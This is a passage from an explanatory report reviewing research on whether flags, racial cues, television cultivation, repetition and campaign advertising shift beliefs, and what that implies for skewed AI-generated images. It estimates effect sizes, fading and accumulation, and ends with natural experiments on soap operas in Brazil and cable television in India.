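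The flag could also push people in opposite directions, and the shifts would cancel out in an average. In *Exposure to the American flag polarizes democratic-republican ideology*, Chan (2017) reported from an experiment with 752 Americans that the flag made Democrats endorse Democratic values more and Republicans endorse Republican values more. But an experiment of this size can reliably detect only a gap between the parties of about d = 0.4 or more, which is large for a glimpse of a flag. If the effect exists at all, the published estimate is probably too high.

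Different studies have reported that seeing a national flag moves people's political views to the centre, moves them to the right, pushes them further apart, or has no effect. Each result came with a plausible explanation. Because context can be used to explain any of these results after the fact, it doesn't predict which one will occur. Testing that explanation requires a preregistered study that specifies the susceptible group and the direction of the effect.

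Flags may well affect how people feel about their country without changing much else. In *Patriotism's Impact on Cooperation with the State*, about 100 people saw either their national flag or an invented one. The real flag raised national pride by d = 0.47 but made no reliable difference to trust in the tax authorities, willingness to cooperate with them or intention to pay tax. The gain in pride (p = 0.02) could itself be due to chance, since it is one result out of six.

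### Race in campaign pictures

Racial cues might work better when they are subtle. Voters who would reject an openly racist slogan may not object to a set of advertisements in which the criminals are Black, since no single picture is explicitly about race. An image generator could easily produce this kind of composition skew for a political purpose.

The evidence on race has the same problem as the evidence on flags. Racial priming predicts that a cue will affect prejudiced voters more than others, and detecting that difference takes a very large sample. Carter and colleagues describe three experiments by Kalmoe and Gross around the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections, in which flags gave Republican candidates a modest advantage among Republicans and people who scored high on patriotism or racial prejudice. Tests with darkened pictures of Obama had similar results, with little or no average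 effect and some signs of a shift among conservatives or people with strong anti-Black associations. These subgroup results are consistent with racial priming but too imprecise to show how large its effect is.

If the cue works only on prejudiced people, many of them will already be voting against the candidate it targets. It could win votes only from people whose prejudice hasn't yet decided their vote, and none of these experiments measured how many such people there are.

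### Which claims about unnoticed pictures still hold

"Unnoticed" can mean that people never consciously saw a cue, or that they saw it but didn't realise it had influenced them. Subliminal pictures are unnoticed in the first sense. *Behavior in Oblivion* recounts that during the 2000 US presidential campaign, critics accused the Republicans of flashing the word "rats" in a television advertisement about Democratic policy, but there are no data on whether viewers missed it. The evidence that subliminal pictures shift political opinions consists mostly of small studies from the laboratories whose findings with visible flags later failed to replicate. The two subliminal flag experiments in Carter and colleagues' files had only 52 and 95 participants. This evidence is too weak to use, and it has little to do with image generators, whose pictures stay on the screen for as long as people care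 to look.

The large studies suggest that visible cues with no bearing on the question, such as a flag beside a ballot or banknotes behind a form, have an immediate effect on attitudes that is probably below d = 0.1 and may be zero. The average of 0.35 from the meta-analyses shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of skewed pictures, and neither should any finding that one glimpse changed votes months later.

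Cues can also affect viewers by giving them information. In *Stars, Stripes, and Perceptions*, the more liberal participants felt less comfortable with a professor, and were less likely to choose the professor, when an American flag was present. They may well have inferred the professor's politics from the flag. The result is exploratory, but it shows how a flag could change opinions of the person beside it without changing the viewer's own politics. Pictures of workers carry information too, so the failures of behavioural priming don't undermine the shifts in frequency beliefs after people saw skewed pictures. Those failures do weaken any explanation of the shifts that relies on unconscious association, as well as the tentative results from implicit tests after image searches.

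Nearly all of these experiments, like the studies of refugee photographs, tested one more exposure to something people had already seen many times. The null results therefore apply to seeing a flag one more time, not to long exposure to a consistent pattern.

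## What does cultivation research show about years of exposure?

Cultivation is the gradual shaping of beliefs about the world by long exposure to a medium's recurring patterns. George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the theory from the late 1960s to explain the influence of television. The theory is relevant to skewed pictures because Gerbner studied what hundreds of programmes have in common rather than the effect of any single one. Studies typically find a correlation of about 0.1 between how much television people watch and how closely their beliefs match what it shows. Researchers still dispute whether television causes that correlation.

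### What television showed

*Cultivation Theory* (Callanan and Rosenberger, 2017) describes three parts of Gerbner's research: a study of who controls the flow of media messages, a count of the patterns in those messages, and a comparison of viewers. For the count, which began in 1967, the team recorded a sample of prime-time and weekend-morning drama every season and noted who appeared, who hurt whom and who got hurt. By 1979 they had coded 1,674 programmes.

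Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980), in *Violence Profile No. 11*, report that 64% of the major characters in prime-time drama from 1969 to 1976 took part in violence as attackers, victims or both. Regular viewers could hardly miss that composition skew, but others were harder to notice. For every ten young female characters who hurt someone, 15 suffered violence, whereas older men were more likely to hurt others than to get hurt. Only 19% of the married female characters had jobs.

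### The mean world

Gerbner and colleagues then wrote survey questions that each had a "television answer". One asked whether about one person in 100 or about ten in 100 is involved in violence in a given week, and ten was the television answer. (Both answers are probably too high. The researchers cite a survey figure of 3.3 violent crimes a year per 100 people over 12, or about one a week per 1,600 people, though some violence never counts as a crime.) They compared light viewers, who watched less than two hours a day in the national surveys, with heavy viewers, who watched more than four.

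Heavy viewers more often gave the answer that matched the world shown on television. They were also more likely to say that most people would take advantage of them, that one can't be too careful, and that people mostly look out for themselves. Gerbner's team combined these three answers into a "Mean World Index", which correlated with viewing at 0.12. Heavy viewers in most groups were also more likely to agree that women should stay at home and that men are better suited to politics.

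The correlations differed between groups, and sometimes reversed. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white ones on average, but those who watched more television were slightly less mistrustful (r = -0.10). Gerbner and colleagues call this mainstreaming, meaning that television draws people with different starting points towards a common view. Daniel Romer of the University of Pennsylvania still thinks cultivation researchers have not fully appreciated the idea, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure*. Gerbner's team also proposed resonance, in which television has more influence on people whose lives resemble what it shows, such as residents of high-crime areas.

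Mainstreaming and resonance together make the theory hard to refute. On the question about weekly violence, 84% of both light and heavy viewers with low incomes gave the television answer. Among richer people, 62% of light viewers gave it, and heavy viewers gave it much more often. Gerbner and colleagues explain this as mainstreaming. But on an index that combined the same question with four others, the correlation with viewing among city dwellers was 0.13 for those with low incomes and zero for those with high incomes, after controls, which they explain as resonance. Television therefore seems to influence mainly the rich in one analysis and mainly the poor in the other, and the theory can explain both results. Mainstreaming would be much better evidence if researchers predicted in advance which groups would converge, and on what.

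### Why frequent images inflate estimates

Gerbner had little interest in viewers' thought processes. L. J. Shrum, a consumer psychologist, proposed a mechanism based on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has watched many courtroom dramas can think of lawyers quickly and takes that ease as a sign that there are many lawyers, without discounting the fictional ones.

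Abdallah and Jöckel explain in *Cultivation and the dual process of dangerous and competitive worldviews* (2022) that Shrum applies this account only to estimates of frequency, which people form when asked. Attitudes and values instead form during viewing and depend on how absorbed the viewer is in the story. If this is right, still pictures should affect frequency beliefs more than attitudes, because a picture of an engineer on a slide has little story for a viewer to become absorbed in.

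*Processes and Effects in the Construction of Social Reality* describes a reaction-time task in which people who watched more television gave higher estimates and answered faster. The link between viewing and estimates weakened when the analysis controlled for speed, as we would expect if ease of recall connects the two. Shrum also found that the link disappeared when people thought their answers through.

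However, Busselle (1997) found no relation between how much television people watched and how easily they could recall examples. The study gave some support to the other half of the account, that people who recall examples more easily give higher estimates. If the effect does depend on quick answers, surveys may overstate how much television affects decisions that people may think harder about, such as choosing a career or hiring someone. Television may still matter as much as surveys suggest for the many judgements people make without much thought.

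### How large the correlation is

A meta-analysis of cultivation research since the 1970s combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples and found an average correlation of 0.107. The average stayed about the same over the decades and differed little between most kinds of study. A meta-analysis from the 1990s found 0.091. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* lists replications in more than a dozen countries, including Brazil, Hungary and South Korea.

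The figure for social media is similar. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) combined 460 effect sizes from 66 samples and found an average correlation of 0.123. The correlations were higher for younger people, for Asian samples, and in studies that measured exposure to a specific type of content instead of social media use in general. They were lower in studies that measured active use. Morgan also co-wrote the 1980 report with Gerbner. People who defend the theory have done much of the summarising, though that doesn't make the averages wrong.

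To see what r = 0.107 means, suppose that viewing time follows a bell curve and compare the quarter of people who watch most with the quarter who watch least. (In the 1978 survey, heavy and light viewers each made up about a quarter of the sample.) People in the top quarter average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and those in the bottom quarter 1.27 below it. The expected difference in their beliefs is therefore

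0.107 × 2.54 = 0.27 standard deviations.

If half of all people agree that most people can't be trusted, about 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers do. If only 10% of people hold the belief, the figures are about 13% and 8%. A randomly chosen heavy viewer would be more mistrustful than a randomly chosen light viewer about 58% of the time. If the belief is a numerical estimate with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, heavy viewers' estimates are about four points higher than light viewers'. That is only slightly more than the roughly three-point shift that Kay and colleagues' formula predicts after one page of pictures of a familiar job, though the beliefs and the measures are different.

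These numbers describe differences between heavy and light viewers, so they would measure the effect of television only if the two groups were otherwise alike. The average is probably also somewhat too high, because smaller samples gave larger correlations, which suggests publication bias. However, measurement error makes any real correlation look smaller, since people report their own viewing inaccurately and an index built from a few blunt questions is a noisy measure of what someone believes.

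### Heavy viewers were different to begin with

People who watch a lot of television tend to have less money and education than people who watch little, and they may have other reasons to be afraid. The sociologists Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch reanalysed the surveys that Gerbner's team had used. Jamieson and Romer (2014) report in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* that both found no cultivation effects after controlling for demographic differences. In Toronto, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for the amount of crime in people's neighbourhoods.

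Such differences can easily produce a correlation of 0.1. If a background trait affects both viewing and belief, it creates a correlation between them equal to the product of its correlations with each. In Gerbner and colleagues' data, education had a correlation of -0.28 with the Mean World Index. If its correlation with viewing were -0.2, education alone would produce a correlation of 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.056, about half the average in the meta-analysis. Two or three such traits would account for the whole average.

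When Gerbner and colleagues controlled for sex, age, income, education, race, newspaper reading and type of area together, the correlation between viewing and their index of beliefs about violence fell from 0.16 to 0.10, which was still clearly distinguishable from zero. But they measured some of these traits crudely, and a control removes only as much of a difference as the measurement captures. They also had no direct measure of illness, unemployment or living alone, any of which could keep a person at home watching television and also make the world look threatening.

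Gerbner's team conceded that the link between viewing and alienation mostly disappears overall with all the controls in place, but pointed out that it survives among people who went to college (r = 0.14). That subgroup had only about 240 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.27.

If people learn from what they see, the kind of programme they watch should also matter. *Life according to television* (Bilandzic and Rössler, 2004) reviewed nine studies of crime programmes, and seven did not find that heavier viewers of these programmes held more crime-related beliefs. In six of the nine, watching other genres was more strongly related to those beliefs than watching crime. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 people, so some of the null results may reflect small samples. But small samples wouldn't explain why soap operas predicted fear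 better than crime drama. Bilandzic and Rössler suggest that fearful people may choose soap operas to escape, or that crime drama may teach a different lesson because the police usually win. An audit that counts violent scenes or male engineers can't establish what viewers learn from them.

Defenders reply that cultivation concerns television as a whole, or "the bucket, not the drops", as Morgan and James Shanahan put it. The large meta-analysis gives them some support, because overall viewing correlated more strongly with beliefs than viewing of particular genres did. But confounding would produce the same pattern, since total viewing time is probably more closely related to a person's health, income and free time than hours of crime drama are. Similarly, the correlation hardly changed as three networks gave way to hundreds of channels, which could mean that television's message is durable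 or that the same sorts of people watch a lot in every decade.

Fear could also lead people to watch more television. Gerbner and colleagues followed 349 pupils at a New Jersey school and found that those who watched more in one year were more fearful and mistrustful the next, even after accounting for their earlier fear, IQ and family's social position. The same analysis found that fear also influenced later viewing. The researchers argue correctly that the two directions don't exclude each other, but this means we can't determine from a survey taken at one time how much of the correlation is due to television.

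### No unexposed group

The cultivation researchers' main reply is that comparing light and heavy viewers understates television's influence, because almost nobody is unexposed. Light viewers still watch some television and live among people who watch more. Gerbner and colleagues argue that if television has influenced everyone, there is no control group, and a small gap between light and heavy viewers may be only part of a larger change.

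How much of television's effect a survey misses depends on how influence builds up. If each daily hour adds the same amount, the gap between people who watch one hour and people who watch five captures four fifths of television's effect on the heavy viewers. But the effect may level off, as it does under the averaging rule that fits the experiments on occupations, in which new examples count for less as they accumulate. If people's own experience is worth 50 examples and puts some risk at 5%, while the examples on television put it at 60%, a light viewer who has absorbed 200 television examples would estimate the risk at 49%, and a heavy viewer with 1,000 would estimate it at 57%. A survey would find a gap of eight points, although television had raised the light viewer's estimate by 44.

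The numbers are invented, and the same eight-point gap could appear if heavy viewers were poorer and television had no effect. So the reply is a good reason not to treat r = 0.107 as an upper limit, but it isn't evidence that the true influence is larger.

A test needs exposure that varies for reasons unrelated to the viewers. Researchers can compare places that received television, or a particular channel, at different times. They can also track changes in what television shows. Jamieson and Romer counted violent sequences in popular US dramas and matched the counts with Gallup polls from 25 of the years between 1972 and 2010. The number of sequences fell from 6.5 an hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996 and then rose again, moving roughly opposite to the rate of violent crime. This helps to separate the influence of television violence from that of actual crime. Income and education are also less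 likely to distort the comparison, because the population's mix of both hardly changes from one year to the next.

After removing long-term trends, Jamieson and Romer found that one more violent sequence per hour of television was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the share of people afraid to walk alone at night near home. Television violence did not predict whether people thought local crime was rising, a perception that followed the real crime rate. This goes against Gerbner's account, in which people become afraid because they come to believe the world is dangerous. Jamieson and Romer suggest that drama frightens people without changing how common they think crime is. If the same holds for skewed images, years of exposure could change feelings about a group while estimates about it stay close to the facts, the reverse of what Shrum's account predicts for still images.

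The result is fragile because the effect became clear only after adjustment for crime rates and people's perceptions of them. The simple correlation between the detrended series was 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with 25 data points. Jamieson and Romer say that only a controlled experiment with long-term exposure could settle the question of cause.

Such an experiment is easier with generated pictures than it was with television. A platform or research team could give thousands of volunteers feeds that differ only in the share of women among the engineers, and survey them every month for a year. Detecting an effect of d = 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group at the end, so the team would need to recruit more to allow for dropouts. Researchers could also measure the beliefs of people who have seen few generated pictures now, while they are still easy to find.

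### Are generated pictures a shared message?

Gerbner's theory assumes that programmes are alike because companies make them for the largest possible audience, and that people watch at certain times of day instead of choosing what to see. James Potter objected in 1993 that Gerbner's team had taken both assumptions for granted. Bilandzic and Rössler conclude that neither holds for things like crime rates and occupational roles, because genres portray these differently and viewers have preferences.

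The assumptions look even weaker for online feeds, which differ from person to person. Boukes, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape*, note that filter bubbles and AI-generated content cast doubt on the idea of a large, uniform audience. These differences may also be why, on social media, beliefs correlate more strongly with exposure to specific content than with general use, since time spent scrolling is a poor measure of what someone saw. Abdallah and Jöckel think the fragmentation is easy to exaggerate, because television, streaming and social media still carry broadly consistent messages.

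Generated pictures could restore some of the uniformity if most of them come from a handful of models, because people with completely different feeds could still see the same skew. Callanan and Rosenberger attribute the sameness of American media partly to mergers, which cut the number of companies behind 90% of its output from 50 in 1983 to six in 2011.

Whether skews add up over years of exposure depends on the type of skew. Gender skews can cancel out, as in Balestri's audit, where the Google and OpenAI generators leaned in opposite directions. Other skews run the same way across products, such as the shortage of Black people that Mucher and colleagues measured and the flattering faces in Alvero and colleagues' ratings. Over the years, a viewer would get a consistent message about looks but a mixed one about which sex is the default.

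People also see much less AI-generated imagery than Gerbner's heavy viewers saw television. Those viewers watched more than four hours a day, and all the drama they saw came from the same few networks. If a tenth of the pictures in a person's feed are generated, a 20-point skew in those pictures shifts the whole feed by only two points. This dilution limits the effect on beliefs about nurses and engineers, whom people also see in photographs and in person. It limits the effect much less for subjects that people see mostly in generated pictures, which might include an obscure trade, a historical period or a small town in another country.

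## Do repeated exposures add up or fade?

The effect of seeing skewed pictures for years depends on how much of each picture's effect remains when the viewer sees the next one. If nothing fades, a thousand tiny shifts add up to a large one, but if most of each shift disappears within days, someone who has seen a thousand skewed pictures may think much like someone who has seen only last week's. Psychologists have mostly studied repetition by showing people the same item again, and political scientists have mostly studied fading with advertisements and news articles. Neither group used sets of different pictures that share a skew, so their results only partly apply here.

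### Seeing the same picture again

People tend to like a neutral, unfamiliar thing more after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, in which liking increased up to about 62 exposures and then declined. This rise and fall appeared for things people looked at but not for sounds. Repetition also affects belief. People judge a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before, which is called the illusory truth effect, so someone can grow tired of a slogan and still believe it.

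Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, tested whether repetition also makes pictures more believable. Participants looked at genuine photographs and AI-generated images. They later saw these again, mixed with new ones, and judged whether each picture showed a real object or event. They rated the repeated pictures as more credible than the new ones, whether or not an AI had made them. The study is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before data collection, which makes publication bias an unlikely explanation for the result.

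In Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*, Guy Grinfeld calls the study the first demonstration of the mere exposure effect with images. Researchers had already shown many times that people come to like repeated pictures, so only the effect on belief is new. The university also reports a stronger effect among sceptical participants, who generally rated images as less credible, and suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition. A simpler explanation is that people who already rate most pictures as credible have little room to rate repeated ones higher.

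The experiment is more relevant to fake images than to skewed ones. A propagandist who wants people to believe that a staged scene happened gains from circulating one picture widely. A skewed set of pictures of engineers doesn't present a particular event as real, and viewers seldom ask whether the man on the slide exists. Even if they became certain that he does, they would have no reason to change their estimate of how many engineers are women. Seeing one picture ten times also gives them only one example of an engineer, not the ten they would get from different pictures.

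Similar pictures might still reinforce each other. If people find a picture easier to take in after seeing others like it, then after dozens of pictures of male engineers, another one may look more natural than a first picture of a female engineer. Grinfeld and colleagues compared pictures that participants had seen with new ones, so any credibility that spread from the old pictures to similar new ones would have shrunk the effect they measured. Measuring that spread would require another group that had seen no similar pictures.

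Repetition also has diminishing returns. Hassan and Barber had 57 Americans read trivia statements (such as one about how long giraffes are pregnant) 1, 9, 18 or 27 times in a single session. A week later, participants rated the statements from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). New statements averaged 3.64, those seen once 4.26, those seen nine times 4.78 and those seen 27 times 4.87. The first reading added 0.62 points, the next eight added 0.52 and the last eighteen added 0.09.

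People may also resist a message they notice someone repeating. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier study in which readers saw the same claim, that microcredits reduced poverty, up to seven times in one newspaper interview. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them. A skew spread across different pictures is harder to notice than a repeated sentence, so it probably provokes less resistance.

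### How quickly effects fade

*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), also a registered report, measured how quickly the illusory truth effect fades. People in the UK sorted trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of some of them alongside new ones, immediately and again after a day, a week and a month. On a seven-point scale, the 567 people analysed rated repeated statements truer than new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. A 2010 meta-analysis had found no such decline, but it mostly compared different studies with different people and tasks.

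The effect faded much faster at first than later. After one day, 57% of it remained, and after a week, 40% did. At the first day's rate of loss, about 2% would have remained after a week.

The effects of political advertising fade faster. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry, which deployed about $2 million of television and radio advertising as an experiment. They randomly assigned when the television ads started in each area and how often they ran, and polled voters every day. The main television ad showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry spoke of pride in Texas. It relied on mood more than argument, which makes it closer to a portrayal skew than most campaign material.

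According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average in weeks when the ads ran. The effect on the following week was close to zero, at -0.17 points. The researchers randomised only 18 media markets (areas that share the same television stations), so they could have missed a small lasting effect, but most of the gain had clearly gone.

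In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) estimated how fast the effects of campaign advertisements fade. They matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with records of which advertisements had run in each respondent's area. An advertisement's effect shrank by half in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, it shrank by half in one to two days, and no effect was detectable after about five days.

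Campaigns choose when and where to advertise, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment. As a check, Hill and colleagues looked at people who never watched television news and found no effect of advertising on them. The half-life also depends on the curve fitted to the data. For the presidential race, one curve gave two days and another gave 11, although the better-fitting curves all had a steep early drop. In that race, 5% to 10% of the effect survived for six weeks.

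Hill and colleagues explain the pattern by how people form opinions. Most people pay little attention to a political message, and when asked for an opinion, they build it from whatever comes to mind, so the message matters only while they can still recall it. A few people weigh each message as it arrives and store the updated opinion, which can outlast any memory of the message. Ordinary pictures in a feed or on a slide get little thought, so on this account their effects on attitudes should mostly be short-lived.

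Persuasion may be stronger for unfamiliar subjects but also fade faster. Hill and colleagues calculated the effect of running two advertisements a day against an opponent's one. The same-day gain was about 2.5 points in the smaller races and 0.5 in the presidential race. But the larger effect faded faster, so after six weeks of this advantage the total gain on election day would be 2.6 points in the smaller races and 2.9 in the presidential race. Skewed pictures of a little-known candidate might likewise shift opinion a lot on the day but little by the next week. Beliefs about an obscure trade, such as wig making, may last longer because no opposing advertisements counter them.

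A short-lived effect can still change behaviour if the exposure comes shortly before people act. Hill and colleagues found that, per viewing, advertisements shown the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect on county vote results as those shown in the previous six weeks.

Some persuasion lasts much longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read newspaper opinion pieces. The pieces moved opinion on their subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the shift lasted at least a month. The advertisements are probably a better guide to how long the effects of images last, because an opinion piece gives reasons that readers can remember and repeat, while a picture of a run-down street does not.

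### Different messages with the same slant

The closest experiments to a skewed set of images used different news articles that all emphasised the same side of an issue. In *What a difference a day makes?* (2013), Lecheler and de Vreese had 1,324 people read an article that presented Bulgaria and Romania, then new members of the EU, as either an economic opportunity or a risk. Some read a second article 15 minutes to two weeks later. A second article with the same emphasis did not systematically strengthen the effect. When the second article had the opposite emphasis, people mostly moved towards its view.

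Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015) tested more repetition in *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*. They had 296 Dutch adults read articles for or against spending more on care for the elderly. One group read a single article, and another read four different articles with the same slant over two weeks. The table shows the gap in opinion, on a seven-point scale, between readers of favourable and unfavourable articles.

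| When the researchers asked | One article | Four articles |
|---|---|---|
| After the first article | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Two weeks later, after the fourth article | 0.13 | 1.12 |
| Four weeks after that | -0.05 | 0.48 |

The effects of the articles added up. The gap more than doubled to about one standard deviation, and nearly half of it remained four weeks after the last article. The effect of a single article had disappeared by then.

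Adding up the articles' fading effects explains the increase but not how long it lasted. The single article's effect fell from 0.45 to 0.13 in two weeks, a half-life of about eight days. If each of the four articles had an initial effect of 0.50 and faded at that rate, the gap after the fourth would be 1.07, close to the observed 1.12. Four weeks later it would be only 0.09, but Lecheler and colleagues found 0.48. Repetition may therefore slow forgetting as well as add new shifts. The standard errors on these gaps are around 0.18, so the half-life is a rough guess, but 0.48 would still be surprisingly large if nothing had slowed the fading.

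The result may not fully apply to pictures. The articles contained several explicit arguments, and participants had agreed to read them. About two thirds of the growth came from people who read the unfavourable articles, and the change among those who read the favourable ones was not statistically significant. Participants also heard little about the issue from anyone else during the study. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of such experiments, concludes that most effects outlast the first exposure, but that how long they last depends heavily on whether people also encounter the opposing emphasis.

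### Two models of accumulation

Simple models show how much depends on forgetting. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of what skewed pictures do.

Suppose that each set of pictures pulls a belief 7% of the way towards what the pictures show, which is roughly the weight that Kay and colleagues found for one page, and that people forget nothing. Each set leaves 93% of the remaining gap, so after n sets the share of the gap that has closed is

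1 − 0.93ⁿ

Ten sets would close about 52% (1 − 0.484) of the gap between what a person believes and what the images show. Someone who believes that 30% of engineers are women, and who sees ten sets in which 10% are, would end up believing about 20%.

In the model, a hundred sets close 99.9% of the gap. This is hard to believe, because people have seen thousands of pictures of nurses and pilots, and Kay and colleagues' participants still knew the real shares fairly well. The averaging rule, under which new pictures count for less as examples accumulate, slows this down only a little. If prior knowledge counts as 92 pictures and each set has eight, ten sets close 47% of the gap and a hundred close 90%. Both versions leave out forgetting and everything else people learn about the job.

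The other model includes fading. Suppose that each exposure adds a shift of size a, and that a fraction ρ (the Greek letter rho) of the accumulated shift survives until the next exposure. After one exposure the total is a, after two it is a + ρa, and after three it is a + ρa + ρ²a. However long this continues, the total never exceeds

a / (1 − ρ)

Suppose each exposure shifts opinion by a = 0.02 standard deviations, far too small for a normal experiment to detect. If half of the shift survives between exposures, the total shift has a ceiling of 0.04 standard deviations, and four exposures produce almost all of it. If 90% survives with the same images, the ceiling is 0.20, and it takes about 22 exposures to reach nine tenths of it. On a question that divides the public evenly, these ceilings correspond to shifts of about 1.6 and 8 percentage points.

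In the 7% model, fading also limits how far repeated exposure can shift someone. If half of the shift survives between sets, the pictures never close more than 13% of the gap, and the person who started at 30% women would settle at around 27%. If 90% survives, the limit is 43% and they would settle at around 21%. Without fading, they would drift to 10%.

The value of ρ depends on how often people see the pictures and how quickly they forget. The next table gives the ceiling in standard deviations for a = 0.02, using half-lives similar to those that Hill and colleagues discuss. They estimated the longest, 30 days, from another study's graph of how long news of American casualties reduced support for the Iraq war.

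| Half-life of the effect | One exposure a day | One exposure a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 days | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 30 days | 0.88 | 0.13 |

With weekly exposure and a half-life of a few days, the long-run effect is about the same as the effect of the latest picture. With daily exposure and a half-life of a month, the long-run effect is more than 40 times that of a single exposure. That figure is unrealistically high because the model gives every exposure the same effect, whereas Hassan and Barber found that later repetitions add less and less.

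Effects stay at these ceilings only while people keep seeing the pictures. Hill and colleagues make the same point about political messages, whose effects can last if the messages keep coming. A campaign that stops posting loses most of what it gained, but a skew in the defaults of a popular image generator continues for as long as people use the product, without anyone paying to maintain it.

### What nobody has measured

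A constant ρ is a simplification, because forgetting slows over time. Suppose each picture's effect faded as the truth ratings did in Henderson and colleagues' experiment, with 57% left after a day, 40% after a week and 21% after a month. Someone who saw one picture a day for a month would accumulate about ten times the effect of a single picture. But a researcher who measured only the first day's loss and assumed the same proportional loss every day after that would predict that the total could never exceed 2.3 times that of a single picture. Testing only the next day could therefore make a skew look several times less serious than it is, and testing only after a month would miss the steep early loss.

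None of the experiments on skewed AI images provides even that much. The experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues and by Alvero and colleagues ended after one sitting, and the three-day follow-up to Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment with photographs measured only implicit associations. The gap extends beyond research on AI. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021), a review of research on news exposure, found that studies which follow people over time are fairly common but few focus on long-term influence.

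Measuring ρ directly for familiar jobs would require very large samples, because detecting a single shift of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people per group. Researchers would have to measure the accumulated total over many weeks instead. It would be easier to start with obscure trades. Vlasceanu and Amodio's pictures of wig makers and similar trades produced a gap of about d = 0.57 within minutes. If half of that gap remained a week later, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect it. Testing separate groups after a day, a week and a month would show how the gap changes over time.

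## What do studies outside the laboratory find?

Most experiments on pictures end within one sitting, so evidence on months or years of exposure has to come from ordinary life, where people choose what they watch. A natural experiment avoids this problem because something outside viewers' control, such as the order in which a television network builds its transmitters, determines who receives a medium and when.

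Suppose a network reaches the town of North in 1980 but the town of South only in 1986. Between 1979 and 1985, annual births per 100 women fall from 14 to 11 in North and from 13 to 11 in South. North's rate fell by three and South's by two, so the estimated effect of the network is one fewer birth per 100 women a year. Lasting differences between the towns, such as wealth or religion, don't affect the estimate because the method compares each town with its own past. Changes that affect both towns, such as cheaper contraception, are subtracted out because South experiences them too. The method also avoids the weakness of the cultivation surveys, which compared keen viewers with other people.

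The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the network, North's birth rate would have fallen as fast as South's. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two towns' birth rates moved together before 1980.

### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used this method in *Soap Operas and Fertility* to study Rede Globo, which makes nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, or novelas. Globo began broadcasting in 1965 and reached different parts of the country in different years. They examined 115 of its novelas and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had one. At 1970 birth rates, a Brazilian woman would have had almost six children. This is a composition skew because one childless heroine is unremarkable, and the pattern appears only across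 the whole set of novelas.

Women within reach of Globo's signal were 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, about 5% below the average rate. According to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), that is comparable to the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling, and the signal can account for about 7% of the overall fall in fertility. Over 35 fertile years, the reduction would add up to about 0.18 fewer children per woman, but the effect varied with age. In a 2008 draft, La Ferrara and colleagues found no reliable effect on women under 25 and the largest effect, 11% of the average rate, on women aged 35 to 44. Women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later.

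These figures cover every woman within range, including those with no television. Only 8% of households owned a set in 1970, compared with 81% in 1991. The effect on women who watched was therefore probably larger, unless viewers passed the novelas' ideas on to their neighbours.

The evidence that Globo's broadcasts reduced births is fairly strong. Brazilian governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so Globo is unlikely to have picked places where families were already shrinking. Births in an area did not begin to fall until the signal arrived there, and its arrival in neighbouring areas made no difference.

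It is harder to show that the novelas mattered, and not television in general. The chance that a character's name from that year's novelas was among an area's 20 most popular baby names was 33% with Globo's signal and 8.5% without it. Births also fell more among women close in age to that year's heroines. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect, although a second channel may add little for people who already watch Globo. The baby names show that viewers were paying attention, but copying a name is a much smaller step than having fewer children.

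The novelas were also far more vivid than pictures on a slide. A typical one drew 60 to 80 million viewers, and its characters lived in recognisable places and celebrated festivals at the same time as the audience. Someone who follows a heroine for months sees what her life is like without children, which a still picture can't show.

### Cable television in India and a reality show in the United States

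A 2009 study by Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found much faster changes. They used a survey of 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003, when 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time. The year cable arrived, women became less accepting of wife-beating and less likely to prefer sons. Fertility fell, and women gained more say in household decisions.

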